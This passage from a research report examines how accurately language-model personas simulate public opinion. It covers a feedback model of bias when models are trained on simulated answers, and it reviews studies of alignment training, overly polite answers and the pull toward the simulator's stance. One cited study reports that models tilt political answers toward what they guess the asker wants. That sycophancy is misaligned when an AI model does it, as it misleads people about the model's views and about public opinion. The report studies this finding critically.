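The following model is this report's own illustration, meant to show when a simulator's bias fades, persists or grows. Take a single policy. Let h be the percentage of the real public that supports it, v the percentage of the time that the simulator supports it with no persona, and s the percentage of simulated citizens who support it. Then

s = h + λ(v − h) + c

The pull, λ, measures how far the simulated answers shift from real opinion toward the simulator's own stance. At λ = 0 the stance has no effect on the personas. At λ = 1 the personas repeat it, apart from c. Above 1, they are further from the public than the simulator is. The last term, c, is error unrelated to the simulator's stance, such as error from outdated training data or from a panel with too many members of one party.

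The developer now trains a model on these answers, with a fraction r of the training signal coming from real people. If training works perfectly, the new model's stance is rh + (1 − r)s. Writing d for the deviation of a model's stance from real opinion, v − h, gives

next d = (1 − r)(λd + c)

If the trained model then serves as the next simulator, the same formula applies again. The table follows four cases, in percentage points.

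| λ | c | r | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 0 | 30 | 14 | 9.2 | 7.8 | settles near 7.1 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.2 | 30 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 5.6 | settles near 5.3 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | keeps growing |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 10 | 9.6 | 9.2 | 8.8 | shrinks toward 0 |

In the top row, the loop contains no human answers and the simulator is biased, yet the model moves closer to the public every time. It inherits bias as well. Of the 14 points left after one generation, 9 come from the simulator's stance and 5 from other error. Whenever (1 − r)λ is below 1, the deviation settles at

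(1 − r)c / (1 − (1 − r)λ)

which does not depend on where it started. The original bias disappears in the long run, and only the error that each generation adds remains.

A bias grows on its own only if (1 − r)λ exceeds 1, which requires simulated citizens who are further from the public than the simulator is. This could happen if alignment training taught a model to give moderate answers in its own voice but left its personas one-sided. Even then, with λ = 1.2, real answers need to make up only slightly more than a sixth of the training signal to reverse the growth.

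Whether systematic bias accumulates depends on λ. Li and colleagues argue that it does accumulate in training, while random noise cancels out. In the boundary case, λ = 1, with c = 5 and no real answers, the deviation does grow by 5 points every generation. With λ = 0.3, the same 5-point error never adds up to more than about 7 points if the model starts out matching the public.

With λ = 1 and c = 0, the model becomes one that Zenil and colleagues analyse. Without real data nothing changes, because the model already reproduces its own output as well as it can. With real data, each generation multiplies the deviation by 1 − r. They also let r vary. If r falls from a half to a third, then a quarter and so on, the deviation still shrinks to zero. If r falls faster, from a quarter to a ninth to a sixteenth and so on, half of the original deviation remains. A developer could therefore use a smaller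 share of human answers in each generation, as long as the share doesn't fall too quickly.

The model simplifies real training. It covers one question, whereas training on one policy can change a model's answers about others. It is linear, but support can't exceed 100%, so no real bias can grow indefinitely. It assumes that λ and c stay the same as the simulator changes, which they may not. It also tracks only the average, so it would not show the loss of variety that researchers call model collapse. The assumption of perfect training matters less, because if each round covered only half the distance to its target, the values would take longer to settle but would end up the same.

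### Laundering and ordinary error

In the earlier invented case, 55% of the public supports a policy, the simulator supports it 95% of the time, and 70% of the simulated citizens support it. The 15-point error equals 40λ + c. Many values of λ and c fit, including λ = 0.375 and c = 0, where all of the error comes from the simulator's stance, and λ = 0 and c = 15, where none of it does.

The pull should be called laundering only if it is well above zero, so that the simulator's own politics come back labelled as the public's. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, use the word more broadly, for any weakly supported claim that gains credibility by passing through a trusted interface without new evidence. By their definition, an untested simulated vote presented as the decision of a citizens' assembly is laundered even if it is correct. They add that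 a better model can't fix this. That is true of the claim's justification, but a better model might well make the claim more accurate.

*Synthetic social data* (2025) warns that the public's actual values go ignored when someone mistakes flawed model answers for genuine opinion. This is equally true of both kinds of error, so the people whom a simulation misrepresents may not care which kind is responsible. But the two errors respond differently to changes in the loop. With a new simulator that supports the policy only 15% of the time, simulated support drops to 40% if the whole error came from the pull. It stays at 70% if the error was all ordinary and the new simulator shares it. If the original simulator is instead trained on its own simulated answers and the poll is run again, the laundered error falls from 15 points to about 6, while the ordinary error stays at 15.

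To tell them apart, a researcher needs real people's survey answers (h), the simulator's answers without a persona (v) and its answers with personas (s), all for the same questions. When s − h is plotted against v − h for many questions, the slope of the fitted line estimates λ and the intercept estimates the average c. Very roughly, λ is about 0.2 for Claude 3 and close to zero for GPT-4 in the term-paper story, since switching the assigned choice moved Claude 3's estimates by 20 points and GPT-4's by 0.3 points. The calculation can't be done for the simulated assembly because Mazeika and colleagues report neither h nor v for the assembly's questions.

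Biased training data and survey error can both distort the slope. Biased data might shift a model's stance and its personas in the same direction, which would produce a slope even if the stance had no influence on the personas. Changing the stance by further training and then repeating the simulation would better test whether the stance causes the shift. Survey error distorts the slope because h appears in both differences. If the true gaps between the simulator and the public have a standard deviation of 15 points and the survey errors have a standard deviation of 5, a simulator with no pull will seem to have a λ of 0.1. Using separate halves of the survey sample for the two differences removes this false slope.

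Measuring only the total error can be misleading because its two parts may cancel. Suppose the simulator's stance is 40 points to the left of the public's, λ is 0.25, and the developer adds prompt instructions that shift every answer 10 points to the right. The simulated public then matches the real one, and so does the model trained on it. But if that model becomes the next simulator and the developer keeps the same instructions, there is no longer a leftward error to offset, so the next simulated public will be 10 points too far to the right.

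## How simulated publics compare with real survey respondents

Most researchers who have compared personas with real people did not record the simulator's own stance, so their results measure a simulated public's total error but not how much of it comes from the pull toward that stance. These results are still the best evidence on whether simulated publics resemble real ones, and they vary a lot. One simulation came within a point of Americans' voting intentions for Congress but missed their views on immigration by 11 points.

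The early successes were more limited than they seemed. Argyle and colleagues' personas included party and ideology, which strongly predict how an American votes. *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that when another team removed those two details, accuracy in predicting votes fell from over 90% to slightly over 60%. By 2024 researchers had also found that models could reproduce overall averages but not the links between people's characteristics and their opinions, as Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, note in their review.

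### Shifted averages

Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, created personas from 1,500 American adults in a representative survey and had OpenAI's models answer as each of them. They did the work for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome. In the first test, the simulated figure for Donald Trump's approval was about 4 points off, and the models did badly on novel questions and on questions that divide the parties less. In the second test, the researchers tried to improve on GPT-4o, the best model from the first. They added each person's voting record and instructions to reason step by step, switched to GPT-5, and finally added each person's opinion of Trump's tariffs.

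GPT-5 with all of this information came within a point of the real figure for the congressional vote, but it was the least accurate of the four versions on Trump's approval. A developer who had tuned the simulation to match the congressional vote would therefore have chosen the version that did worst on approval. The same version was off by 11.3 points on whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or offer them legal status. Sampling error in the survey can't explain that gap, because a poll of 1,500 has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

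Shor and colleagues used more questions, 30 policy items that the Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey, put to more than 17,000 Americans in 2021. Their draft's tables list about 30 models, although its abstract says 18. The median error was 6.5 points for the best two models, Gemma 2 27B and Grok 4.1 Fast, and about 23 for the worst. Even the better models had large errors on some questions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash identified the majority side correctly on 26 of the 30, but its largest error was 27 points. Errors of this size may be tolerable for a first guess at whether a policy is popular, but they are more of a problem for Mazeika and colleagues' method, which trains a model to match the exact split.

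How closely simulated answers match real ones also depends on how the model is asked. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models on ten questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes. The models answered as the persona in one version, and in the other estimated the probability that such a person would choose each option. The probability estimates were closer to the real totals, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence between 0.011 and 0.023, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 for the single answers. This measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

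Chen and colleagues describe the lower scores as "essentially the human distribution", but small numbers on this scale can be misleading. On a yes-or-no question that divides real people evenly, a score of 0.011 corresponds to a gap of about 12 percentage points, and 0.072 to a gap of about 30. The 0.072 is the average for single answers from Llama-3.3-70B. That model also cast every vote in the assembly experiment, again one letter at a time. These results aren't reassuring about the assembly's accuracy, but they are only a rough guide to it, because the ten questions differ from the assembly's and the same score means a smaller gap on a lopsided question.

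Errors can also enter when the personas are written, before anyone asks them a question. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how much of each persona a model had written. The simplest personas had only an age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. For the second kind, a model filled in facts such as income and occupation. For the third, it also added politics and hobbies, and for the fourth, it wrote a free-form description of the person. They made 1,000 personas of each kind for every state and had Llama 3.1 70B vote as each of them.

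The census-only personas came closest to the real presidential result in 2024. The more of a persona the model had written, the further left the result moved, and the personas with free descriptions gave the Democrats every state. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though the model's training data presumably covered those elections. Li and colleagues also had each of six models vote as personas that the others had written, and the bias remained. The descriptions were cheerful, with many words like "community" and "proud" and little mention of hardship, which may partly explain the bias.

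Argyle and colleagues took their mix of people from a survey. Li and colleagues' richer personas let the model influence that mix, and models are not very good at getting it right. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for random samples of Americans, one sample of 200 had the right balance of men and women but was 21% Black, compared with 12% in the census. It included nobody who had left school between ninth and twelfth grade, though about 6% of the population had. Mazeika and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using census profiles. Castricato and colleagues' dataset is more exposed to it because a model wrote many of the personal details.

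### Too little variety within groups

Simulated members of a political party disagree with one another less than real members do. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, compared personas with real respondents in three American surveys. Each persona had a real person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The standard deviation of opinions within a party was 83% to 91% of the human figure for Alibaba's Qwen3.8, about 60% for Google's Gemma 4, and 41% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which they tested on one of the surveys.

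Too little variety can also shift the average. Suppose 60% of every group favours a carbon tax, and each persona gives her group's most likely answer. Simulated support is then 100%. This probably explains much of the gap between Chen and colleagues' two ways of asking, since a model can express a 60–40 split in a probability estimate but not in a single answer.

More randomness restores some variety to simulated answers, but the variety comes from personas that change their answers when asked again. In one of Bang and colleagues' surveys, people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, and 8.1% of their answers moved to the other side of the scale. With the usual remedies for low variety, such as more random sampling or longer life stories, Qwen's personas switched sides on 15% to 18% of their answers. This inconsistency hardly affects a single vote share, but in a simulated deliberation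 it would be hard to tell whether an argument had persuaded a persona or the model had merely drawn a different answer.

The lack of variety also appears outside politics and among non-Americans. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees, from a sample of 263, and asked 68 questions about their work. The simulated employees used less of the answer scale. A real person's answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, compared with 0.79 for a simulated person's.

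### Exaggerated differences between groups

On political questions, models more often exaggerate the differences between groups than blur them. Bang and colleagues found that the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one. In one of the most extreme results from Chen and colleagues, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For the median combination of question and group on the GSS, the models overstated the share of variation that the group explains by 3 to 10 percentage points.

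National totals can hide errors of this kind. When GPT-3.5 Turbo simulated Shor and colleagues' respondents, its mean error was 18 points for Democrats, 17 for independents and 30 for Republicans, but only 10 for the whole sample. The overall error can be this small only if the groups' errors partly cancel, for example because the simulated Democrats are too far left and the simulated Republicans too far right. Suppose real support for a policy is 70% among Democrats and 40% among Republicans, while simulated support is 90% and 20%. In a sample with equal numbers from each party, both totals are 55%, but if 60% are Democrats, real support is 58% and simulated support is 62%.

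The instruction in the assembly's prompt for Democrats to avoid far-left views works against the usual exaggeration, but the instruction for Republicans not to be moderate probably adds to it.

Every model in Shor and colleagues' comparison had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. One would expect this if a left-leaning stance affected the personas, though a shortage of text by ordinary Republicans could also cause it. Shor and colleagues also conclude that models fail on rare groups such as Black Republicans, but their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo support this only in part. The mean error was 27 points for the 121 Black Republicans and 29 points for White Republicans. However, the model correctly predicted which side most Black Republicans took on only half of the questions, compared with 83% for White Republicans.

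The Lithuanian results are more favourable. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one detail of a persona at a time and measured how far the answers moved. Changing the persona's role at work, such as from manager to non-manager, moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.46 among real respondents. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with 0.44 among real respondents, so the models slightly understated that difference. The questions were about work and the personas had no political party, which may be why the models didn't greatly exaggerate the differences between groups. If so, exaggeration is a bigger risk for developers who simulate political values than for those who simulate employees' views on a reorganisation.

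### Wrong relations between answers

A simulated public can match the real public's average answer to every question while its members hold unrealistic combinations of opinions. Bang and colleagues looked at pairs of largely unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, and found that simulated people's answers were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Political scientists have long held that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue and that only the politically engaged have consistent ideologies, so the simulated public resembled a population made up entirely of the engaged.

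Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested these relations more thoroughly by scoring how well simulated answers reproduce the statistical structure of real ones. The best of the 37 models scored 0.81, compared with 0.89 for the same 100 employees' real answers and 0.82 for a standard statistical method with no language model, fitted to other employees' answers. The direction of the relations was usually right, which might be enough for a pilot study. But researchers using the simulated data to study how one attitude leads to another would have found significant effects on four of seven pathways that showed none in the real data.

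This type of error could do little harm in the assembly experiment, where only each panel's vote share counted, but it would do more in a simulation where citizens negotiate. People can compromise on carbon taxes and veterans' benefits when they care about the two issues in different combinations, and a public of ideologues has fewer of those combinations.

### Sensitivity to wording and order

Real people also react to how a pollster words a question, so some sensitivity is realistic. But models react even to changes that should make no difference. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, 9.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers changed and 10.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's did. Repeating the identical prompt changed 1.1% and 2.6%, respectively. Writing the persona as a sentence instead of a list changed about 9% of answers. Mazeika and colleagues probably asked each question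 with the options in both orders, which accounts for the effect of option order but not of persona format.

Shor and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo simulate 200 respondents 100 times, shuffling the order of the facts in each persona every time. Simulated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. That range overstates the typical variation because it compares the two most extreme runs. The standard deviation across runs was 4 points for that question and as low as 1.3 for others, and some of this variation probably comes from the model's ordinary randomness rather than the shuffling.

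Models also overreact to changes that do affect people. Bang and colleagues used an experiment in which respondents had read a news-style passage on crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus before rating government spending. Real respondents' opinions on the passage's topic moved by 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for Qwen's personas and 0.45 for Gemma's. Qwen did reproduce the pattern of which passages moved which opinions, with a correlation of 0.85. *Probable but Not Valid*, a 2026 paper on synthetic respondents, cites a related success in which simulations predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters.

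A simulated assembly whose members hear evidence, as Mazeika and colleagues' did not, might therefore move in the right direction but much too far.

### Results outside the United States

Chen and colleagues repeated their test on 16 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS), with respondents from 63 countries. They compared each model with a lookup table that predicts a person will give the most common answer among other real people with similar demographics. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it estimated probabilities, except for the last row, which comes from single answers.

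| Measure | United States (GSS) | 63 countries (WVS) |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals whose answer the model's best guess matched | 58.9% (lookup table: 58.9%) | 27.7% (lookup table: 38.8%) |
| Log-loss, a penalty for giving the real answer a low probability | 0.84 (lookup table: 0.81) | 1.88 (lookup table: 1.85) |
| Divergence from the real totals | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| Answers that changed when the options were reversed | 9.8% | 14.3% |

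The model did worse on the international survey by every measure, but not all of the difference is cultural. Exact matches are harder to get on the WVS because most of its questions have ten-point scales, while the GSS questions have two to four options. The American personas also included a party and an ideology, which the international ones lacked. A cleaner test would ask American and international personas the same questions and include the same kinds of details in every persona.

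The lookup table is a useful comparison because it had the same problem with long scales. The model's best guesses were 11 points less accurate than the table's, but its log-loss, which takes all of its probabilities into account, was only slightly worse. Log-loss is probably the more relevant measure for a developer who needs vote shares rather than predictions about individuals.

The models also produced false divisions within the international sample. Real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, but the simulated groups differed by 74 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers. Such errors matter more to a developer who wants an AI to reflect the values of the whole world than to one who cares only about Americans.

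The best results from outside the United States come from Chile. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) used 1,482 face-to-face interviews from a 2024 random-sample survey and gave 16 of its questions to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5. For some questions about trust in institutions, more than 90% of the simulated answers matched the respondents' answers. GPT-4o-mini, which they examined in more detail, was about as accurate for men as for women and for urban as for rural respondents, and slightly more accurate for people aged 45 to 59 than for the youngest adults. It did poorly on questions about whether democracy is always preferable and whether the economy would improve.

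These results show that a model can do well on some questions in a non-English-speaking country. They are less impressive than they first appear, because González-Bustamante and colleagues compared the models with one another, not with a lookup table or other simple rule. The fit was especially good for trust in political parties and Congress. But if nine in ten Chileans distrust the parties, a program that always answers "no confidence" or "low confidence" will be right about nine times in ten. Attitudes to democracy and the economy may divide people more, which would make them a better test.

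Neither the Chilean nor the Lithuanian study included an American comparison group, so they can't show how much less accurate simulations are outside the United States. The Lithuanian sample also wasn't nationally representative, since it was 76% women and came from an anonymous online questionnaire. Still, the evidence fits what one would expect from models trained mostly on English text, that simulations of foreign publics can work but a developer has less reason to trust them without a local survey.

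### Newer and larger models

Very small models simulate survey respondents poorly. In Chen and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B matched only about half of individual answers on the GSS, while the three larger models matched 56% to 59%. Among larger models, more advanced ones have not reliably been more accurate. In Shor and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 mini had a slightly larger median error than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo (9.7 points against 8.9), and Gemini 3 Flash had the same median error as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

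Of the models Bang and colleagues tested in October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest in any of these comparisons, had the most exaggerated results. Party explained 7.6 times as much of the variation in its answers as in real people's, against 2.5 to 4.3 times for the two open models. The test wasn't quite fair, because GPT-6.1 Sol answered all of a persona's questions in one go, which may have encouraged consistency, and it ran with little reasoning. Bang and colleagues also found that personas with stable personal quirks were more realistic, so the errors come partly from the method.

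Newer models may do better, but a developer can't assume that a model simulates a public accurately just because it is good at mathematics or programming.

### Questions that no survey has asked

Almost all of these comparisons use questions that pollsters had already asked, often for decades, so the models' training data may include the results. Shor and colleagues chose a 2021 survey precisely because they could be reasonably sure that every model's training data extended that far. A model could score well on such questions by predicting opinion or by reproducing published polls, and the totals would look the same in both cases.

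Memorization doesn't fully explain the results. Li and colleagues' simulations drifted left even for elections whose results were probably in the model's training data. In the Lithuanian test, models could reproduce at most 4.7% of the questionnaire's items word for word, and those that reproduced more didn't score better. This rules out only verbatim recall as the explanation, since a model can have learned roughly how people answer a question without being able to reproduce its exact wording. The most direct evidence that memorization matters comes from Verasight's first test, in which the models came close on Trump's approval but did badly on novel questions.

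There is some encouraging evidence that models can predict answers to questions that resemble ones people have already answered. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) gave three models between 20% and 80% of a set of human answers and had them predict the rest. The models generally beat two simple methods based on how similar the questions were in meaning, so they were probably doing more than copying the answer to the most similar question. However, these models had real answers to work from, unlike the assembly's citizens.

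The lookup table in Chen and colleagues' test also had an advantage, because it used real answers to the very question being predicted. A developer with a new question would have no such answers, so a model that could tie with the table without them would be very useful. Some models did tie with it on the GSS, but the questions were old, so the models may have been trained on the poll results.

The gap is wider still for the assembly. Its outcomes include the gift of a kayak and the shutdown of an AI, and a simulation's accuracy on survey questions about abortion or trust in banks gives little idea of how well it would predict people's choices between such outcomes.

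## Whether the errors come from pretraining, alignment training or the model's own opinions

A developer who finds that a simulated public is inaccurate needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. If alignment training causes the errors, a base model might simulate people better. If the questions draw out overly polite answers, different wording might help. And if the answers lean toward the simulator's own stance, a simulator with a different stance might correct this, if one exists.

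### Base models and their aligned versions

The best way to isolate the effect of alignment training is to compare a base model with the aligned model made from it. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each model was given two tasks based on 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey. In emulation, the model plays one respondent at a time in a free-text interview, and another model sorts its answers into the survey's options. In estimation, the model predicts what share of a group would choose each option.

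The table gives the percentage of simulated answers that would have to move to a different option to match the real ones, averaged over the whole public and six groups, including Republicans and Protestants.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, aligned | Estimation, base | Estimation, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
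| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

Alignment training added 12 to 20 points of error when the models played respondents, but made little difference or helped slightly when they estimated shares. The assembly experiment used the combination that did worst here, an aligned model playing one person at a time. Its developers could have asked the same model to estimate each vote share instead, which would also have been cheaper.

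The base models weren't especially good either. Their error was about the same as the 27.1% that giving every option an equal share would have produced. On a second measure, which gives credit for near misses, they beat the equal-shares guess in 20 of 21 comparisons. Still, much of the error was present before alignment training and came from pretraining or the interview method.

Alignment training also changed the type of error. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the aligned models roughly doubled them. The exaggerated party differences in other simulations may therefore come largely from alignment training. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that an aligned model plays every respondent through its Assistant character. They acknowledge the simpler possibility that alignment training just makes a model's output less varied.

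As Grief-Albert and colleagues note, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) had already found that base models' opinions were closer to human survey data. The paper also found that models over-represent progressive views compared with the American public.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, tested 13 pairs of base and aligned models on 20 datasets. A perfect match with the human answers scored 100, and a guess of equal shares scored 0. On questions where people mostly agree, the aligned versions scored up to 40 points higher. Their advantage shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. Above that level, alignment training did harm and the base models scored higher.

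Hu and colleagues also divided the average effect into two parts. The aligned models lost 1.74 points because their answers were less varied, and gained 6.46 for other reasons, probably because they follow instructions better. The comparison is imperfect because the aligned models stated their estimates in words, while the researchers read the base models' estimates from the probabilities of the answer letters. Still, the result fits the pattern in the smaller study, and it is bad news for a developer who mainly wants to know what the public thinks about contested policies.

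Outside researchers can't easily follow the advice to use base models, because companies don't release the base versions of their most advanced models. But the companies have those versions, and they are also the most likely to train a model on a simulated public.

### Answers that are too polite

Some of the changes from alignment training are deliberate. Companies don't want a chatbot to insult religious groups, but some real people insult them, and a simulated public should include those people.

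*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models, each in a base and an aligned version. Each prompt stated an identity and an attitude toward a group, such as a Muslim who dislikes atheists, and the model had to give that person's opinion of the group. A third of the prompts specified dislike, and about a third of the base models' answers were negative, compared with about 9% of the aligned models'. The base models' answers matched the stated attitude nearly 80% of the time, about 20 percentage points more often than the aligned models' did. Even when the prompt told them not to respond as an AI assistant, the aligned models did so in almost a quarter of their answers.

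The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers asked the same personas about cargo shorts, so the aligned models had trouble playing hostile people rather than people in general.

Alignment training doesn't always make a simulated public more left-wing. In a second test, Lyman and colleagues had the models list four words to describe each party, as 1,322 real Americans had done. Both the real respondents and the base models used negative and extreme words more often for Republicans than for Democrats. The aligned models greatly reduced this difference. This made them fairer to Republicans than the public was, which is an error in a simulation even though it may be desirable in a chatbot.

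Survey researchers call the tendency to give the respectable answer social desirability bias. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, measured it in three aligned models, using questions from a large American election survey. Their score is positive when simulated people favour the respectable answer more than real people do, and it can't exceed 1. It averaged 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.12 for Llama-3.1-70B. The average for Llama-3.1-70B understates its error, because the model favoured the respectable answer too much on some questions and too little on others, and these errors partly cancelled out. Ignoring direction, its average gap was 0.18.

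Chapala and colleagues then tried four changes to the prompt. The most successful asked what "this respondent" would think, instead of asking the model directly, and worded some questions more neutrally. The average gap, ignoring direction, fell from 0.31 to 0.25 for the small Llama and from 0.20 to 0.15 for GPT-4.1-mini, but rose from 0.18 to 0.22 for the large Llama. Only the small Llama's improvement was clearly bigger than the variation between questions. Third-person wording may help because it makes the task more like estimation, though the researchers consider the mechanism an open question.

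The other changes helped little. Reversing the direction of a question sometimes altered its meaning. A preamble that promised no judgment and asked for sincerity, as is standard with human respondents, widened GPT-4.1-mini's gap by 0.065. Asking a model for its "genuine thoughts" might well bring out its own stance, which could explain the increase.

On every question that had a respectable answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one, so a bias toward respectable answers is hard to separate from a political bias in these results. The question on drug addiction helps a little, because left and right hardly differ on it. GPT-4.1-mini and the large Llama both gave the respectable answer too often there, which suggests that some of the bias isn't partisan. On gay marriage, the large Llama chose "Favor" less often than real people did, which neither kind of bias explains.

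Politeness can also make a persona's details irrelevant. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a real man with a mid-level education who agreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. His simulated version strongly disagreed, explaining that he valued education equally for both "despite past societal norms favoring boys." On half of the 16 questions, the models produced arguments for the same side whatever the person's background. Yu and colleagues blame training on human preferences, but they tested no base models, so the paired comparisons are better evidence on that point.

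### Whether the errors point toward the simulator's own stance

An error from alignment training counts as laundering only if the pull, λ, is well above zero. But the simulator's own stance is harder to measure than it seems. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a model's answers to political questions depend partly on the asker it infers. When the prompt didn't identify the asker, the models guessed 75% of the time that the asker wanted the answer typical of Democrats. Describing the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree moved the answers only slightly to the right, but partisan cues moved them much more. A model's apparent stance may therefore partly reflect sycophancy.

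The errors may also come from a tendency to say yes. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), two large models without a persona voted for all but four of 47 proposals. Their votes were closest to those of the centre-left and liberal groups, which the paper interprets as a sign of progressive bias. But a model that approved nearly everything would resemble whichever groups had approved the most proposals.

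Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, reduced the second problem by including a reversed version of each proposal. They recorded how four models voted by default, with no voter profile, and then had the models vote on behalf of 100 fictional Americans as both delegates and trustees. A delegate predicted how the person would vote, while a trustee estimated how each outcome would affect the person over time and chose the better one.

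On 15 policies without expert agreement, the delegates' votes matched the model's default 57% to 65% of the time. The trustees' votes matched it 72% to 83% of the time when they gave most weight to the long term. Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%. Where experts do agree, the models' defaults matched the experts, so the same shift toward the default looked like better judgment. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for instance, rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

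The fictional voters have no real votes to compare with these results, so λ can't be calculated directly from them. If real people would have split evenly on each policy, λ would be 0.14 to 0.30 for the delegates and 0.44 to 0.66 for the trustees. The members of the simulated assembly were closer to delegates. A developer who wanted something more like a real assembly might ask the personas to reflect on what would be best in the long run, but their answers would probably then reflect more of the simulator's own opinions.

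Jang and colleagues report all three quantities needed to estimate λ, for eight policy choices from South Korean surveys. Their simulator was OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The table shows the percentage that chose the first option.

| Choice | Real people | No persona | Demographic persona | Detailed persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment over growth | 68 | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Penalties over voluntary effort | 54 | 18 | 38 | 43 |
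| Climate adaptation over energy transition | 70 | 1 | 89 | 97 |
| Renewables over recycling technology | 51 | 100 | 76 | 12 |
| Flexible work over higher parental-leave pay | 61 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| More childcare over a better curriculum | 58 | 100 | 90 | 79 |
| Tax benefits over cash support | 56 | 0 | 15 | 11 |
| Easier housing loans over reserved housing | 53 | 49 | 97 | 98 |

With demographic personas, the simulated answers erred toward the model's own stance on six of the eight questions. With detailed personas, they did so on five, barely more than the four expected by chance. Fitting a line through these points gives a λ of about 0.40 for the demographic personas and 0.13 for the detailed ones, both well below 1. The line has to pass through zero because the order of the options is arbitrary. With only eight questions, the standard errors are large, about 0.22 and 0.28, so the second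 estimate is compatible with no pull toward the model's stance.

The pull toward the model's own opinions accounts for about 31% of the squared error with demographic personas and 3% with detailed ones, so most of the error has another source. On housing, the model without a persona was almost evenly divided, as the public was, yet nearly every persona chose easier loans. On climate strategy, the personas overshot the public in the direction away from the model's stance. Either the persona descriptions or playing a Korean citizen produced lopsided answers that the model wouldn't have given otherwise.

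The detailed personas reduced the pull but not the overall error, which averaged 31 points against 30. These figures come from one model and from trade-offs that mostly lack an obvious left and right side, and the pull could easily be stronger on partisan questions. The real respondents had also ranked longer lists of options, and the researchers derived the two-way split from those rankings.

Elections offer some indirect evidence that it is. A political moderate should be the persona most exposed to the pull, because the description says least about how the person votes. Kang (2026), in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, found that simulated South Korean moderates voted for progressive candidates 97% of the time. Balanced descriptions of moderates, party cues and an instruction not to reason as an AI reduced this to 59%. *General Decision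 Models* (2026) reports a simulation of 330,000 American voters in 2024. When the simulation used demographics alone, every state it got wrong was one that Trump won and it gave to Harris. Neither study compares these errors with the simulator's stance question by question, so a shortage of text by conservative voters could also explain them.

Asking a model to estimate public opinion may not entirely remove the pull of its own opinions. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would, and the two answers differed only about 10% of the time. But the two answers ought to agree on matters of common sense. Asking the same two questions about abortion or immigration would be a better test.

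### Using a different model as the simulator

If the simulator's stance does leak into the answers, a developer might use another company's model to play the citizens, but that helps only if the other model has different opinions. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utilities of 23 models over the same outcomes and found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, ranked the outcomes more similarly. They suspect the cause is pretraining on overlapping data. If so, switching between large models would change the answers little.

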